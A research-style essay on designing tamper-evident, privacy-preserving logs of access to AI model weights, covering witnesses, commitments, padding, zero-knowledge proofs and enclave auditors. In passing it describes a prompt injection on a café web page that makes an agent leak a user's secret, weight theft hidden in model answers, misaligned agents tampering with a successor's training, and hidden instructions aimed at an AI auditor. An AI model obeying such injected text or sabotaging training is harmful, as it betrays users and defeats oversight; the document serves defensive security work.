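Much of the public guidance on protecting weights builds on *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by RAND, a US research organization. The report defines five security levels. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) summarize them in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*: level 1 is likely to stop amateurs, level 3 is likely to stop criminal syndicates or insiders, and level 5 might stop the top-priority operations of the world's most capable hackers. In May 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published the first version of their *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which covers data centres that aim for level 5.

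RAND advised developers to reduce the number of people authorized to access the weights and to set up programmes against insider threats. For either purpose, a developer needs to know who has used the weights and how. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, propose a general format for recording events in a model's life. Its fields include the actor, the system, the type of event, the model and the time, and approvals are events in their own right. Adapted to weights, a record might look like this:

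| Field | Example | What an investigator could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Person or service | Employee 04417 | Whom to ask about the access |
| Machine | Research server 212 | Whether the access came from an approved machine |
| Model file | Name and hash of a saved version of the model | Exactly which version someone used |
| Action | Copied | Whether a second copy now exists |
| Approval | Request 9031, approved by two managers | Who authorized the access, and for what purpose |
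| Time | 3 March, 14:20:07 | Whether the record fits door-entry and network records |

The developer has to decide what counts as one access. If a model consists of 500 files and the developer loads it onto 2,000 servers, one record per file per server would mean a million records for a single rollout. The developer could instead write one record for the whole job and include a hash of the full list of files and servers. That would keep the log manageable, but the developer would have to store the list separately and produce it on request.

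An accurate record can also miss a theft. Rinberg and colleagues study an attacker who has taken over a server that runs a model and hides pieces of the weights in the model's ordinary answers to users. The log would show only that an authorized server had loaded the weights. If the model is one terabyte and the service sends out about a terabyte of data each day, the theft could take roughly a day. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that checking the answers against what the model should have produced would extend the theft to more than 200 days.

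### DeepMind Health's plan for hospital data

Neither this guidance nor the proposals below give an example of an AI developer that has an outside witness check its records of access to model weights, although a developer could do this without announcing it. The closest precedent is a 2017 plan by DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google's parent, to log access to patients' data.

DeepMind's health division processed data for London's Royal Free hospital and ran Streams, an app that alerted hospital staff to patients with acute kidney injury. In July 2017 the UK's data protection regulator ruled that the hospital had broken the law when it gave DeepMind patients' details to test the app.

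In March of that year, *Trust, confidence and Verifiable Data Audit* (Suleyman and Laurie, 2017) had announced a log that would record each use of a patient's data and the reason for it. An entry might show that Streams had checked a blood test against the national formula for detecting kidney injury. Laurie had co-designed Certificate Transparency, and the new log would also use a Merkle tree. Hospitals or national bodies would check that nobody had altered the log. Hospital staff could search the entries in real time and set alarms for unusual activity, and patients might eventually get access too.

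The hospitals controlled the data, so they were entitled to read the entries and could judge whether each use was legitimate. A witness could not do this for weight-access records whose contents were hidden. Suleyman and Laurie also considered outsiders with fewer rights, but left that problem for later. For example, a patient group might want to know whether an algorithm had run on a set of records without being allowed to see whose records they were.

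They also listed "no blind spots" among the main technical challenges, since the log would be useless if software could read data without creating an entry. To rule this out, they planned to combine mathematical proofs about the software with expert audits of the code and data centres. They were also interested in ways to guarantee trustworthy hardware.

In October 2017 the British privacy group medConfidential told an AI industry body that the project was "vital for AI safety at scale". DeepMind had by then promised to start the project that year. In DeepMind Health's *Independent Reviewers* (2017), a reply to the outside panel that scrutinized its work, the company said it would begin by logging every access to patient data, whether by a person or a machine, and would give hospitals reports on these accesses.

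The following June, the company stated in the annual report of the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) that it was still developing the system and would "eventually" let third parties audit the logs. King (2018) also wrote, in *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018*, that the company was "continuing to build" the system.

In November 2018, DeepMind announced that Streams and its team would move to Google. According to Research Professional News, the move ended the review panel. Google confirmed in August 2021 that it would shut down Streams, Business Insider reported. The companies appear to have neither launched the log nor formally cancelled it.

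*DeepMind Health*, by the design firm IF, describes the firm's work on the project. IF built prototypes of a log for patients and auditors, but the only product it took into hospitals was a device that verified clinicians' identities. Its research also showed that people found the prospect of a complete log overwhelming, so IF designed a version that revealed more detail only on request. An engineer with thousands of access records would probably need something similar.

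### Audit trails and logged disclosures

Ojewale and colleagues' audit trail covers a model from training data to deployment. Their format allows extra rules for particular uses, such as requiring approval before each deployment. A developer could add a similar rule for copying weights.

Ojewale and colleagues protect the trail with a hash chain, which links each event to the one before it, as CONIKS links its signed roots. But computing the hashes involves no secret, so someone who controls the file can change an event and recompute the hashes from that point on. Deleting the latest events also leaves a valid chain. The researchers suggest signing the events or registering the trail's hashes with an outside service, but their sample program uses only the chain. A checker also has to read every event, which a developer would not allow for weight access unless the trail contained commitments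 instead of readable records.

*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem of unlogged access more directly. Its system, CORDE, relies on confidential computing, in which software runs in a hardware-protected area that even the computer's owner cannot look into. The hardware also lets outsiders verify which program is running there. In CORDE, an AI model processes a user's data inside such an area. Before anything derived from that data can leave, a second protected program must log the exact contents, the recipient and the reason. The user can later read all the log entries about her data.

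In one demonstration, a user told an AI agent a secret and later asked for a café's opening hours. A malicious instruction on the café's web page made the agent send the secret to an outside address. The agent's answer contained only the opening hours, but the user could see in the log what the agent had sent. Logging before each disclosure made a standard set of agent tasks take 0.44% longer.

CORDE prevents split views without a witness. Before the user submits any data, her device checks that the AI service is tied to a log with a particular public key. The device later accepts her history only if it can be verified with that key. She has to trust the hardware manufacturers and whoever reviewed the software.

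Shiina and colleagues designed CORDE for users' data, but a developer could apply the same rule to weights by storing them encrypted and releasing the decryption key only after the log had confirmed an entry. The log would still not record access to unencrypted copies outside the protected system, such as a backup.

Another way to limit blind spots is to account for everything a data centre does. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes registries of the work that AI chips perform. Inspectors would verify the declared work and check that too little chip time was left over for a forbidden training run. This would not help much with weight access, because copying a file takes almost no chip time.

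### An illustrative design

The following design is an original illustration, not a published proposal, and nobody has tested it. It files weight-access records the way SEEMless and OPTIKS file encryption keys. Suppose Nadia, employee 04417, copies a model at 14:20, and this is the 58th access under her name.

1. The access system writes the record and numbers it 58.
2. It draws a random 32-byte string r and computes the commitment C = H(r || record).
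3. It computes VRF(employee || counter), here for employee 04417 and counter 58. The output fixes the entry's position in a prefix tree.
4. At 15:00 the developer adds all the entries from the past hour to the tree. Each leaf holds a commitment and the number of the hour. The developer sends the new positions, the commitments and the new root to the witness.
5. The witness keeps its own copy of the tree. It checks that each new position was empty, adds the entries and confirms that it gets the same root. It then signs the root and publishes it, and never signs a second root for the same hour.
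6. The developer gives Nadia the record and r, so that she can open the commitment.

In step 3, the employee number and the counter must each have a fixed length. Otherwise, the third entry for employee 12 and the 23rd for employee 1 would both have the label "123".

The hour number in each leaf prevents backdating. If the developer wrote a false record in June and dated it 3 March, the leaf would still show that it arrived in June. But the developer can change a record freely within the hour, because the witness has not yet signed anything that covers it. To prevent this, the access system could give Nadia a signed promise at 14:20, like the temporary bindings in CONIKS.

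At 1,000 entries an hour, the log would hold 8.76 million entries after a year. An inclusion proof would contain about 24 hashes, or 768 bytes. The VRF proof and the random string would bring the total to 880 bytes, not counting the record itself and the signed root.

The witness would receive a 32-byte position and a 32-byte commitment for each entry, which comes to 64 kilobytes an hour, or about 560 megabytes a year. A witness that did not store the tree would also need the hashes along each path, for a total of roughly 18 megabytes a day. That is a tiny fraction of what an auditor of WhatsApp's directory has to download. An ordinary laptop could handle the weight-access log, so a university group or a small non-profit could be a witness, and the developer could have several.

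### How an engineer would check her own entries

Nadia's laptop requests entries 1 to 58 and proof that there is no entry 59. It also compares the root it receives with the one the witness published, to rule out a split view.

As in OPTIKS, an entry must be valid only if all the lower numbers under the same name are also in the log. Investigators must reject any other entry. Then Nadia's single absence proof shows that she has seen every valid entry under her name. After the first check, she needs only the new entries and one new absence proof. For ten accesses a day, that would be about 10 kilobytes.

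These checks would be most useful if someone had stolen her login. Banerjee and Aarne describe a hypothetical attack in which Chinese operatives use deceptive emails to steal the credentials of several engineers at an AI company, then poison the training data. If operatives used stolen credentials to copy weights instead, the engineers might notice log entries from times when they weren't working. But an engineer who had stolen the weights herself would have no reason to report an accurate entry.

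If Nadia denies making an access that the log records, the log cannot show whether she or the developer is right. CONIKS had the same problem with key changes that the user's old key had not signed. The developer could require her to approve each access with a personal security key and include the signature in the record. An entry without a valid signature would then not count as evidence against her. An attacker who controlled her computer might still trick her into approving an access, so a signature would not prove that she intended it.

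Nadia is also in a weaker position than someone who uses a messaging app. The developer pays her salary, probably supplies the laptop and the software that checks the log, and may forbid her to show the records to outsiders. Her check could restrain the developer only if she could report a false entry to the witness or a regulator without risking her job, and if someone outside the company had reviewed the software she runs.

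Some names in the log would have nobody to check the entries filed under them. When an engineer leaves the company, the developer should add a final entry that closes her label, much as OPTIKS records closed accounts, and investigators should reject any entry filed under it afterward. The developer could also invent an employee and file accesses under that name, so investigators would need a reliable staff list to compare with the names in the log.

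### Accounts that belong to software

Programs probably access weights far more often than people do, to load models onto servers, save new versions during training and run tests. These programs use service accounts, which are logins for software. The log can file their entries in the same way, under the account's name and a counter, but no employee would recognize a false entry from memory.

Each service account therefore needs a named custodian, an employee who receives the random strings for the account's entries and is responsible for checking those entries. Suppose an account creates about 500 entries an hour. The custodian cannot read them all, but software can compare them with the company's list of scheduled jobs. If the log shows 501 loads and the schedule shows 500, the custodian investigates the extra one. The schedule has to come from a separate system, or an attacker could add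 the same false job to both records.

The custodian should not be the person who administers the account, or she could approve her own misuse of it. For the same reason, a developer should not rely on an AI agent that can access weights to check its own log entries. Banerjee and Aarne include misaligned AI agents among the possible attackers, since a model might try to tamper with the training of its successor.

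### A simpler log without a VRF

A developer could leave out the VRF and the prefix tree and put the commitments in chronological order into a Merkle tree like the one Certificate Transparency uses. The random strings would hide the records just as well, and the witness would have much less to do. To check that a log of 8.76 million entries had only been added to, the witness would need at most 25 hashes, or 800 bytes.

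This log would be enough for an investigation after a suspected theft. At 1,000 entries an hour, it would hold 168,000 commitments for a given week, and the developer would have to open them all to show an investigator every access in that week. The investigator could see if any remained unopened. With records of about 300 bytes, the week would come to roughly 56 megabytes.

The developer might claim that it had lost some of the random strings. The investigator would then know how many entries were missing and when the developer had added them, but not what they contained. To guard against this in either design, the developer could encrypt each record and its string so that only the investigator could decrypt them, and have a third party store the encrypted copies.

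Nadia, however, could not confirm that she had seen her complete history. The developer could show her 58 entries and prove that each was in the log, but leave out a 59th entry under her name, hidden among millions of unopened commitments. To rule this out, she would have to see everyone's records, or the developer would have to provide a zero-knowledge proof covering every commitment in the log.

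| | With a VRF | Plain commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Data the witness needs each hour | About 64 kilobytes | At most 800 bytes |
| Investigator can check a single record | Yes | Yes |
| Investigator can see every record from a given week | Yes, if the developer opens them all | Yes, if the developer opens them all |
| Investigator can get one employee's full history without seeing other people's records | Yes | No |
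| Employee can check that her history is complete | Yes | No |
| Secret key that would let a thief find an employee's entries | Yes | None |

The last row is a reason to prefer the simpler log. As in SEEMless, anyone with a stolen VRF key and the witness's data could work out when each person accessed weights.

Developers can also let staff review their own accesses without this cryptography. An ordinary internal web page that listed Nadia's recent accesses would help her notice a stolen login. The VRF is useful when the developer, or someone who controls its systems, might hide entries from her. If a developer mainly wants outsiders to trust an investigation after a theft, the simpler log is probably the better place to start.

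### What a witness could assert

In the design with a VRF, an honest witness could assert the following about each hour:

- The developer delivered this root by a certain time, and the witness signed no other root for that hour.
- Every entry from the previous hour is still in the log, unchanged.
- The developer added a certain number of entries, such as 1,000.

If an investigator later obtained a record, its random string and an inclusion proof, the witness's signature would also show that the record existed by a particular hour. For example, the developer could not write a new explanation in June for Nadia's access and claim it dated from March.

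The witness cannot tell whether a record is true or detect accesses that the developer never logged. It also cannot judge whether an access was appropriate, because it sees neither the approval nor the reason.

A single witness might collude with the developer and sign a second version of the log. The developer could reduce this risk by requiring signatures from several witnesses, as Signal does with its auditors. As with Signal, they would have to agree in advance on how long a signature could be missing.

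They would also need a rule for late roots. If no root arrived at 15:00, the witness could publish that fact but could not tell whether the cause was a fault or an attempt to hide something. The rule could, for example, require the developer to deliver the missing root within a day and to explain the delay publicly if it did not.

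## What a weight-access log would reveal about staff, infrastructure and working patterns

Each hour, the witness in this design receives a batch of positions and commitments, which it can count but which reveal no names, machines or reasons. By combining these counts with what it knows about the developer from other sources, such as news reports and former employees, the witness might work out who uses the weights, how the developer organizes its systems, or when something unusual is going on. Most of what follows is inferred from messaging systems, encrypted databases and published figures on AI workloads. Remedies without a source are untested suggestions.

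### Staff in a group of hundreds

The VRF hides the names in the labels and the commitments hide the records, as in a messaging app's log, but this log covers far fewer people. If 300 people were allowed to access the weights, a fact from outside the log that fits one person in 100, such as a speciality or a time zone, would narrow the candidates to three. The same fact would narrow WhatsApp's 3 billion users only to 30 million.

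A single opened record can therefore reveal a lot. Suppose the record of Nadia's 58th access, on 3 March, leaks from an investigation. The record identifies her, the model and the machine, and the request number may lead to the two managers who approved the access. If the record of her 94th access, on 17 March, also leaks, anyone who sees both can work out that she used the weights 36 times in two weeks.

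The developer can limit this by committing to each field separately, with its own random string, and combining the commitments into one hash. It could then show an investigator the model and the action but keep the name hidden. The investigator needs the entry's position to check that it is in the log, but not the VRF proof, so the label and its counter can stay hidden too.

The leak from absence proofs also matters more here than in a messenger. Anyone who has seen proof that Nadia has no 59th entry and also receives the witness's data can tell in which hour she next uses the weights. The developer should therefore let only Nadia and authorized investigators look up her entries. If the witness acts as an investigator, the developer should change the VRF key afterwards.

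A stolen VRF key would do the most damage, because an intruder who also had the witness's data could test a list of staff against the whole log, or against only the current tree if the developer changes trees as in OPTIKS. At 600 real accesses an hour, a year's log would contain about 5.3 million real entries, and one processor core computing 10,000 VRF outputs a second would find them all in about nine minutes. The intruder could also recognize most of the fake entries, because they match no name, so the theft would undo any padding.

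The developer could give each person a random 16-byte tag and use it in labels instead of the employee number, which would make a staff list useless for this purpose. One registration entry, filed under the employee number, would commit to the tag, so the developer could not secretly give Nadia two tags. An intruder with only the VRF key could still find out who had registered, but not when they used the weights.

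McMillion suggests that a messaging service can answer an erasure request under privacy law by deleting the random string behind a commitment. In a weight-access log, this would destroy the evidence of access. The developer would need a legal basis for keeping the strings for a fixed period and should announce that period in advance. Otherwise it could blame a missing record on an erasure request.

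### Machines, sites and models

Machine names, locations and file names stay inside the commitments, which are 32 bytes long whatever they contain. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the British defence think tank RUSI, suggests how sensitive such details are. It sorts the access that outside evaluators might need into three levels and puts full hardware and network specifications in the deepest.

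The way a developer divides up its logs could itself reveal details of its infrastructure and plans. If it kept a separate log for each data centre, the witness would learn how many data centres it had, which were busiest and when a new one opened. Separate logs for each model would be worse, because a new log could disclose an unannounced model months before its launch. The developer can avoid both problems by merging all entries into one log and sending it from one address under one signing key, but a fault in that log would then affect every site.

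What counts as one access also affects what the log reveals. If every server writes its own record each time the developer loads a model, the witness could infer the size of the fleet from the number of records. Writing one record per job avoids this.

### Training runs, launches and incidents

Timing alone can reveal what people are doing. *DP-Sync* (Wang, Bater and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a building whose sensors back up encrypted data whenever they detect someone. One person enters at 7:00, and the database administrator sees backups at 7:00:00, 7:00:10 and 7:00:20. If only the third floor has three sensors ten seconds' walk apart, the administrator knows where the person went without decrypting anything.

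Large training runs also follow a pattern, because the developer regularly saves the weights and reloads them after a failure. *PHOENIX* (2026) cites figures for a run on about 100,000 AI chips. The run fails about every 18 minutes, and the system saves the weights every 100 steps, or roughly every 33 minutes if training is uninterrupted. According to *GoCkpt* (2025), the training of Meta's Llama 3 was interrupted every three hours on average over 54 days.

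At eight chips per server, 100,000 chips need 12,500 servers. If each server recorded its own reload, the restarts would add more than 40,000 entries an hour. From these entries, the witness could see when the run began and ended. It could also estimate the size of the cluster from the time between restarts, since larger clusters generally fail more often. If each job made a single record instead, the restarts would add only three or four entries an hour, too few to notice among hundreds of others.

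A launch is harder to hide in this way, because many separate jobs load the new model within a short time. The response to a suspected theft could also cause a burst, as staff check files and move copies. An intruder who could read the witness's data might then realize the developer had noticed the theft.

### Filling 1,000 slots an hour

The developer can hide the count by sending exactly 1,000 entries every hour and making up any shortfall with fakes. At 32 bytes each, the commitments come to

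1,000 × 24 × 365 × 32 bytes ≈ 280 megabytes a year,

and the positions take up the same again. If the log contains 600 real accesses an hour on average, 40% of the entries are fake. A messenger's padding could take terabytes a year, but here the whole log would fit on a cheap memory stick.

If real accesses arrive independently of one another, the number in an hour follows a Poisson distribution with a standard deviation of about 24, the square root of its mean. The limit of 1,000 is more than 16 standard deviations above the mean, and the chance that real accesses exceed it in any given hour is less than 1 in 10⁴⁸.

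But accesses to weights are unlikely to be independent. *ServeGen* (2025) found that Poisson models often describe users' requests to AI services poorly, because requests tend to come in bursts. *A Year in LLM Serving* (2026) found that traffic to a model often stays heavy or light for some time. These studies measured requests, which do not each load the weights, but when demand rises a service starts more copies of the model, and each copy has to load them. *Hierarchical Autoscaling for Large Language Model Serving with Chiron* (2025) puts the loading time at 15 seconds to a minute, so a burst of requests could quickly produce a burst of log entries.

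The limit is therefore most likely to fail during a launch or an incident, when the developer most wants to hide its activity. If a launch adds 5,000 accesses to the usual 600 in one hour, the log has room for only 1,000 of the 5,600.

The developer could delay the other 4,600. In an ordinary hour it has 400 spare slots, so the queue would take about 11½ hours to clear. The witness would notice nothing, but the developer could alter the records while they waited. To prevent this, it could reserve one slot an hour for a commitment to the entire queue, even when the queue was empty. That slot would look like any other, but an investigator could later open it and check that the developer had neither dropped nor changed a waiting record.

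A higher limit would be simpler. The witness would receive 5.6 gigabytes a year with 10,000 slots an hour, or 56 gigabytes with 100,000, which is about one day's download for an auditor of WhatsApp's directory. The developer should change the limit only on dates fixed long in advance, because an increase shortly before a launch would reveal that the launch was coming.

Adding random noise to the size of updates requires fewer fake records than filling every empty interval. In one of Wang and colleagues' methods, the owner of a database counts the new records at regular intervals, adds a random number to the count, and sends that many records. If there are too few real records, the owner adds fakes, and if there are too many, some wait for a later update. The noise provides differential privacy, which means that seeing the updates changes an observer's odds that a particular record exists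 by at most a factor of e^ε, where a smaller ε means more privacy. With ε = 0.5, the factor is about 1.65. In a test on New York taxi records, this method increased the stored data by about 5%, whereas filling every empty minute with a fake more than doubled it.

The guarantee covers only one record, but a launch produces many related ones. Wang and colleagues note that for l related records the factor can rise to e^(lε). For 500 accesses and ε = 0.5 that is e²⁵⁰, which is no protection. To hide all 500 with a factor of 1.65, the noise would have to change the hourly count by about 1,000 entries on average, up or down. Noise is therefore of little use for a log this small, because logging entries at a constant rate would take fewer fake entries and hide the count completely.

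### Publishing less often

The developer could also send its entries once a day or once a week. The table shows the effect on an unpadded log with 600 independent accesses an hour when an event adds 500 more.

| Time between roots | Average number of entries | Standard deviation | How far 500 extra entries stand out | Longest wait for a signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 600 | 24 | 20 standard deviations | One hour |
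| One day | 14,400 | 120 | 4 standard deviations | One day |
| One week | 100,800 | 317 | 1.6 standard deviations | One week |

With daily roots, the witness can still tell that something happened, but not at what time. Weekly roots would probably hide the event from the witness, but Nadia might then have to wait a week to check an entry against a signed root. Rinberg and colleagues describe a theft through a model's answers that could take about a day. With weekly roots, the developer could discover such a theft and rewrite the records before the witness signed the next root.

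Longer epochs also make padding more effective. A log with 24,000 slots a day has the same total number of slots as one with 1,000 an hour, but it can fit 9,600 accesses above the daily average at any time of day, which is more than enough for the launch with 5,000 extra accesses.

The developer could get this benefit, without leaving records open to change for a day, by fixing each record immediately inside protected hardware and sending the witness a root once a day. The hardware-protected log in Shiina and colleagues' CORDE confirmed a record in about 43 milliseconds during agent tasks and handled up to 877 records a second in a separate test. However, outsiders would have to trust the hardware until the witness signed the root.

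The roots should also leave at fixed times, because a late root may reveal an outage or an incident. A similar problem arises between rival states that want to check each other's use of AI chips. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper by Cankaya from the US non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes that hashes leave the data centre in batches or at random times, so that their timing carries no information. Each deliberate fault could still leak one bit, so the paper also proposes that the two sides agree on how many faults to tolerate. A developer and its witness could likewise agree on how many late roots to tolerate.

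### Real accesses disguised as padding

Padding also gives a dishonest developer a new excuse for withholding a record. The simplest fake entry is 32 random bytes that correspond to no record, so there is nothing to open. If an investigator asked about a slot that contained the record of a theft, the developer could claim it was this kind of padding.

Each commitment should therefore include the entry's type:

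C = H(r || type || record),

where the type is "access" or "fake". In an investigation, the developer would have to open every slot from the period in question as one or the other. The commitment is binding, so the developer could not open a real access as a fake. It could still claim to have lost a random string, but the investigator would count that slot as unexplained.

Opening every slot shows the investigator how many real accesses took place in each hour. If the investigation concerns one model, the developer can use the separate field commitments to open only the type and model fields in each slot, and then open the full records for that model.

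This remedy prevents the developer from changing its account later, but the developer can still mark a real access as fake from the start, which has the same effect as not logging it.

### Proving that every access had two approvals

With complete padding, the witness receives the same amount of random-looking data every hour. A developer that logged nothing and sent 1,000 random values an hour would pass every check. The witness's signature would then show only that the log's contents had not changed, and might give an empty log undeserved credibility.

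Zero-knowledge proofs could add some substance. Suppose the developer's rule is that two people must approve every access. For each entry, it would prove that it knows a record and a random string for which the following are true:

- The record and the string produce the commitment in the log.
- The type is "fake", or the record contains valid signatures from two different approvers.
- Both approvers are on a staff list whose hash the developer has already published.
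- Neither of them is the person who used the weights.

The witness would learn that the rule held for every real entry, but not which entries were real or who had approved them. The developer could no longer use random bytes as fake entries, because it would have to know what each commitment contains. It could still fill the log with properly marked fakes.

This should be practical for such a small log. Frankle and colleagues' slowest proofs for court orders took a couple of minutes to create. At two minutes each, 1,000 proofs an hour would keep about 33 computers busy, and proofs of the same size would take up 2.5 gigabytes a year. Checking two signatures is more complicated than the statements they tested, so the real requirements could be higher. *Speranza* (2023), a privacy-friendly system for signing software packages, is also small enough for its auditors to check that every update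 to every package is correct. Doing the same for a messenger's directory would take far too much computation.

If an engineer had to act in an emergency with only one approval, the developer could not produce the proof for that entry, and the witness would know from the missing proof that something had happened. To avoid this, the rule would need an "emergency" type that the proofs could treat as valid. The developer could then publish the number of emergencies once a quarter, with a proof that the number was correct. Adding noise to this number without such a proof would be risky because whoever sets the noise can distort the result, as Hicks and colleagues warn in their paper on VAMS.

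The proofs cannot show that the approvers thought about the request, or that they exist. A developer could invent two managers and sign in their names, just as it could invent an employee. Hicks and colleagues also point out that some rules depend on human interpretation, such as a rule that a doctor may access a record only in the patient's interest. Deciding whether an engineer needed a copy of the weights takes the same kind of judgment.

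Zero-knowledge proofs could also help employees. *Certificate Transparency with Privacy* (2017) describes a proof that a log does not contain a particular entry, without revealing the entry. Suppose Nadia has the developer's signed promise to log an access, but the developer never logged it. With a similar proof, she could show the witness that the developer had broken a promise without revealing which one, and so without giving her name. In a group of 300, though, the developer might still guess who had complained.

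### Opening a sample to an inspector

Someone has to read the records to answer questions of judgement. An inspector could visit the developer and read a random sample, as long as the witness had signed the root before anyone chose the entries. A developer that knew in advance which hours an inspector would examine could keep those records in order and neglect the rest, much as Volkswagen programmed cars to behave differently during emissions tests (*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, 2025).

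If the inspector draws 500 slots at random, she gets about 300 real accesses and 200 fakes. If 1% of the real accesses broke a rule, the chance that she finds at least one of them is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

If a single entry in a year's log is false, 500 draws from 8.76 million slots have about a 1 in 17,500 chance of finding it. Sampling can therefore expose routine carelessness, but it is very unlikely to catch a single theft. Cankaya relies on the argument that sampling deters cheating when the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty for getting caught exceeds the expected gain. A stolen frontier model could be worth so much that a 1 in 17,500 chance of detection would not deter a thief.

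Sampling also weakens the padding. From the share of fakes in her 500 slots, the inspector could estimate the average number of real accesses to within about 45 an hour. If she drew all 500 slots from the hour of a launch, she would learn how busy that hour was, so the developer would probably want her to sample from a whole quarter or year.

A program in a hardware-protected area, or enclave, could read the whole log and report only the result. A year's records of 300 bytes each, with their random strings, come to about 2.9 gigabytes, so the program would not need to sample. It could check every approval, compare accesses with staff holidays and job schedules, and find a single suspicious entry among millions, provided the entry was accurate.

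*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) puts an AI auditor in an enclave so that it can also answer questions that require judgement. The auditor reads private files and may answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Rowstron tested it by asking whether the code for 21 computer science papers matched the papers' descriptions. For an access log, an inspector might ask whether the reasons given for copying weights last month fit the projects that management had approved.

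An answer chosen from four options conveys at most two bits, so a session of 40 questions can reveal at most 80 bits. Rowstron considers this limit enough to protect large secrets such as model weights, but it would not protect staff names. Picking one person out of 300 takes just over eight bits, so 80 bits could identify nine people. The developer would have to review the questions as well as limit their number, for instance by refusing any question about an individual.

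The developer could also try to manipulate the auditor by hiding instructions in a record, such as in the reason given for an access. Rowstron does not claim to prevent this. His system keeps a signed record of everything the auditor has read, so the manipulation leaves evidence. An outsider can see that evidence only if the developer discloses the signed record, for example under a court order.

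### Whether secrecy has to block outside checks

Hurel and colleagues, who consulted 39 experts, report that developers restrict outside access because of security concerns, while evaluators lack the information they need. They cite research showing that some major companies give outsiders almost no access to unreleased models. Each additional person with access is another target for hackers, and the risks Hurel and colleagues list include stolen credentials and access that lasts longer than intended.

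*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) adds that evaluators also have secrets. They do not want developers to see their test questions, because a developer could then train its model to pass. The paper calls it a mutual privacy problem when each side needs information that the other wants to hide. It argues that current practice mainly protects developers, who can walk away from voluntary agreements if they dislike the terms. An inspector of access records would face the same problem, because she would want to keep her questions secret while the developer would want to review them to protect its staff.

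*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that technology can reconcile the two sides. The researchers tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on private questions from the industry group MLCommons, using an enclave on an Nvidia H100 chip. Before sending anything, each side could check which software was running. Google did not see the questions, and the testers did not see the weights. Each side could hide parts of its code, as long as those parts used only approved functions that cannot send data out. The researchers believe this was the first test to protect both a company's frontier-class model and another organization's closed benchmark.

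In such a system, the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer would have to collude to see the data. Google supplied both the model and the cloud, so the testers' protection against Google depended on the chip manufacturers. Companies in one country may accept that, but Cankaya thinks rival states are unlikely to trust commercial chips, and proposes that each side check the results on its own computers inside the monitored data centre.

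Access records should be easier to inspect in this way than models. They are small and have a fixed format, and the program that reads them needs no access to the weights. The witness's signed root also prevents the developer from preparing a special set of records for the inspection, a problem that Trask and colleagues did not have to face. Secrecy is therefore a weak reason to refuse a witness, and only a somewhat stronger one to refuse an inspection inside an enclave.

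Unlogged accesses are the harder problem, and here secrecy does conflict with outside checks. *Accountable authentication with privacy protection* (2023) presents Larch, a system in which an outside log service must take part in every login, so that each login leaves a record without revealing to the service which website the user is visiting. A witness could play a similar role if it held part of the key that decrypts the weights. The developer could not then open an encrypted copy without creating a log entry, although access to unencrypted copies would still go unlogged.

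But the witness would have to respond the moment someone needed the weights, so it would see when each request arrived. To hide the pattern, the developer would have to send fake requests around the clock and keep enough spare capacity to launch a model without delay. If the witness's computers failed, the developer could not load its own models. Few companies would accept that risk for a service with millions of users, but some might for rare and sensitive actions, such as copying the weights to a new site.
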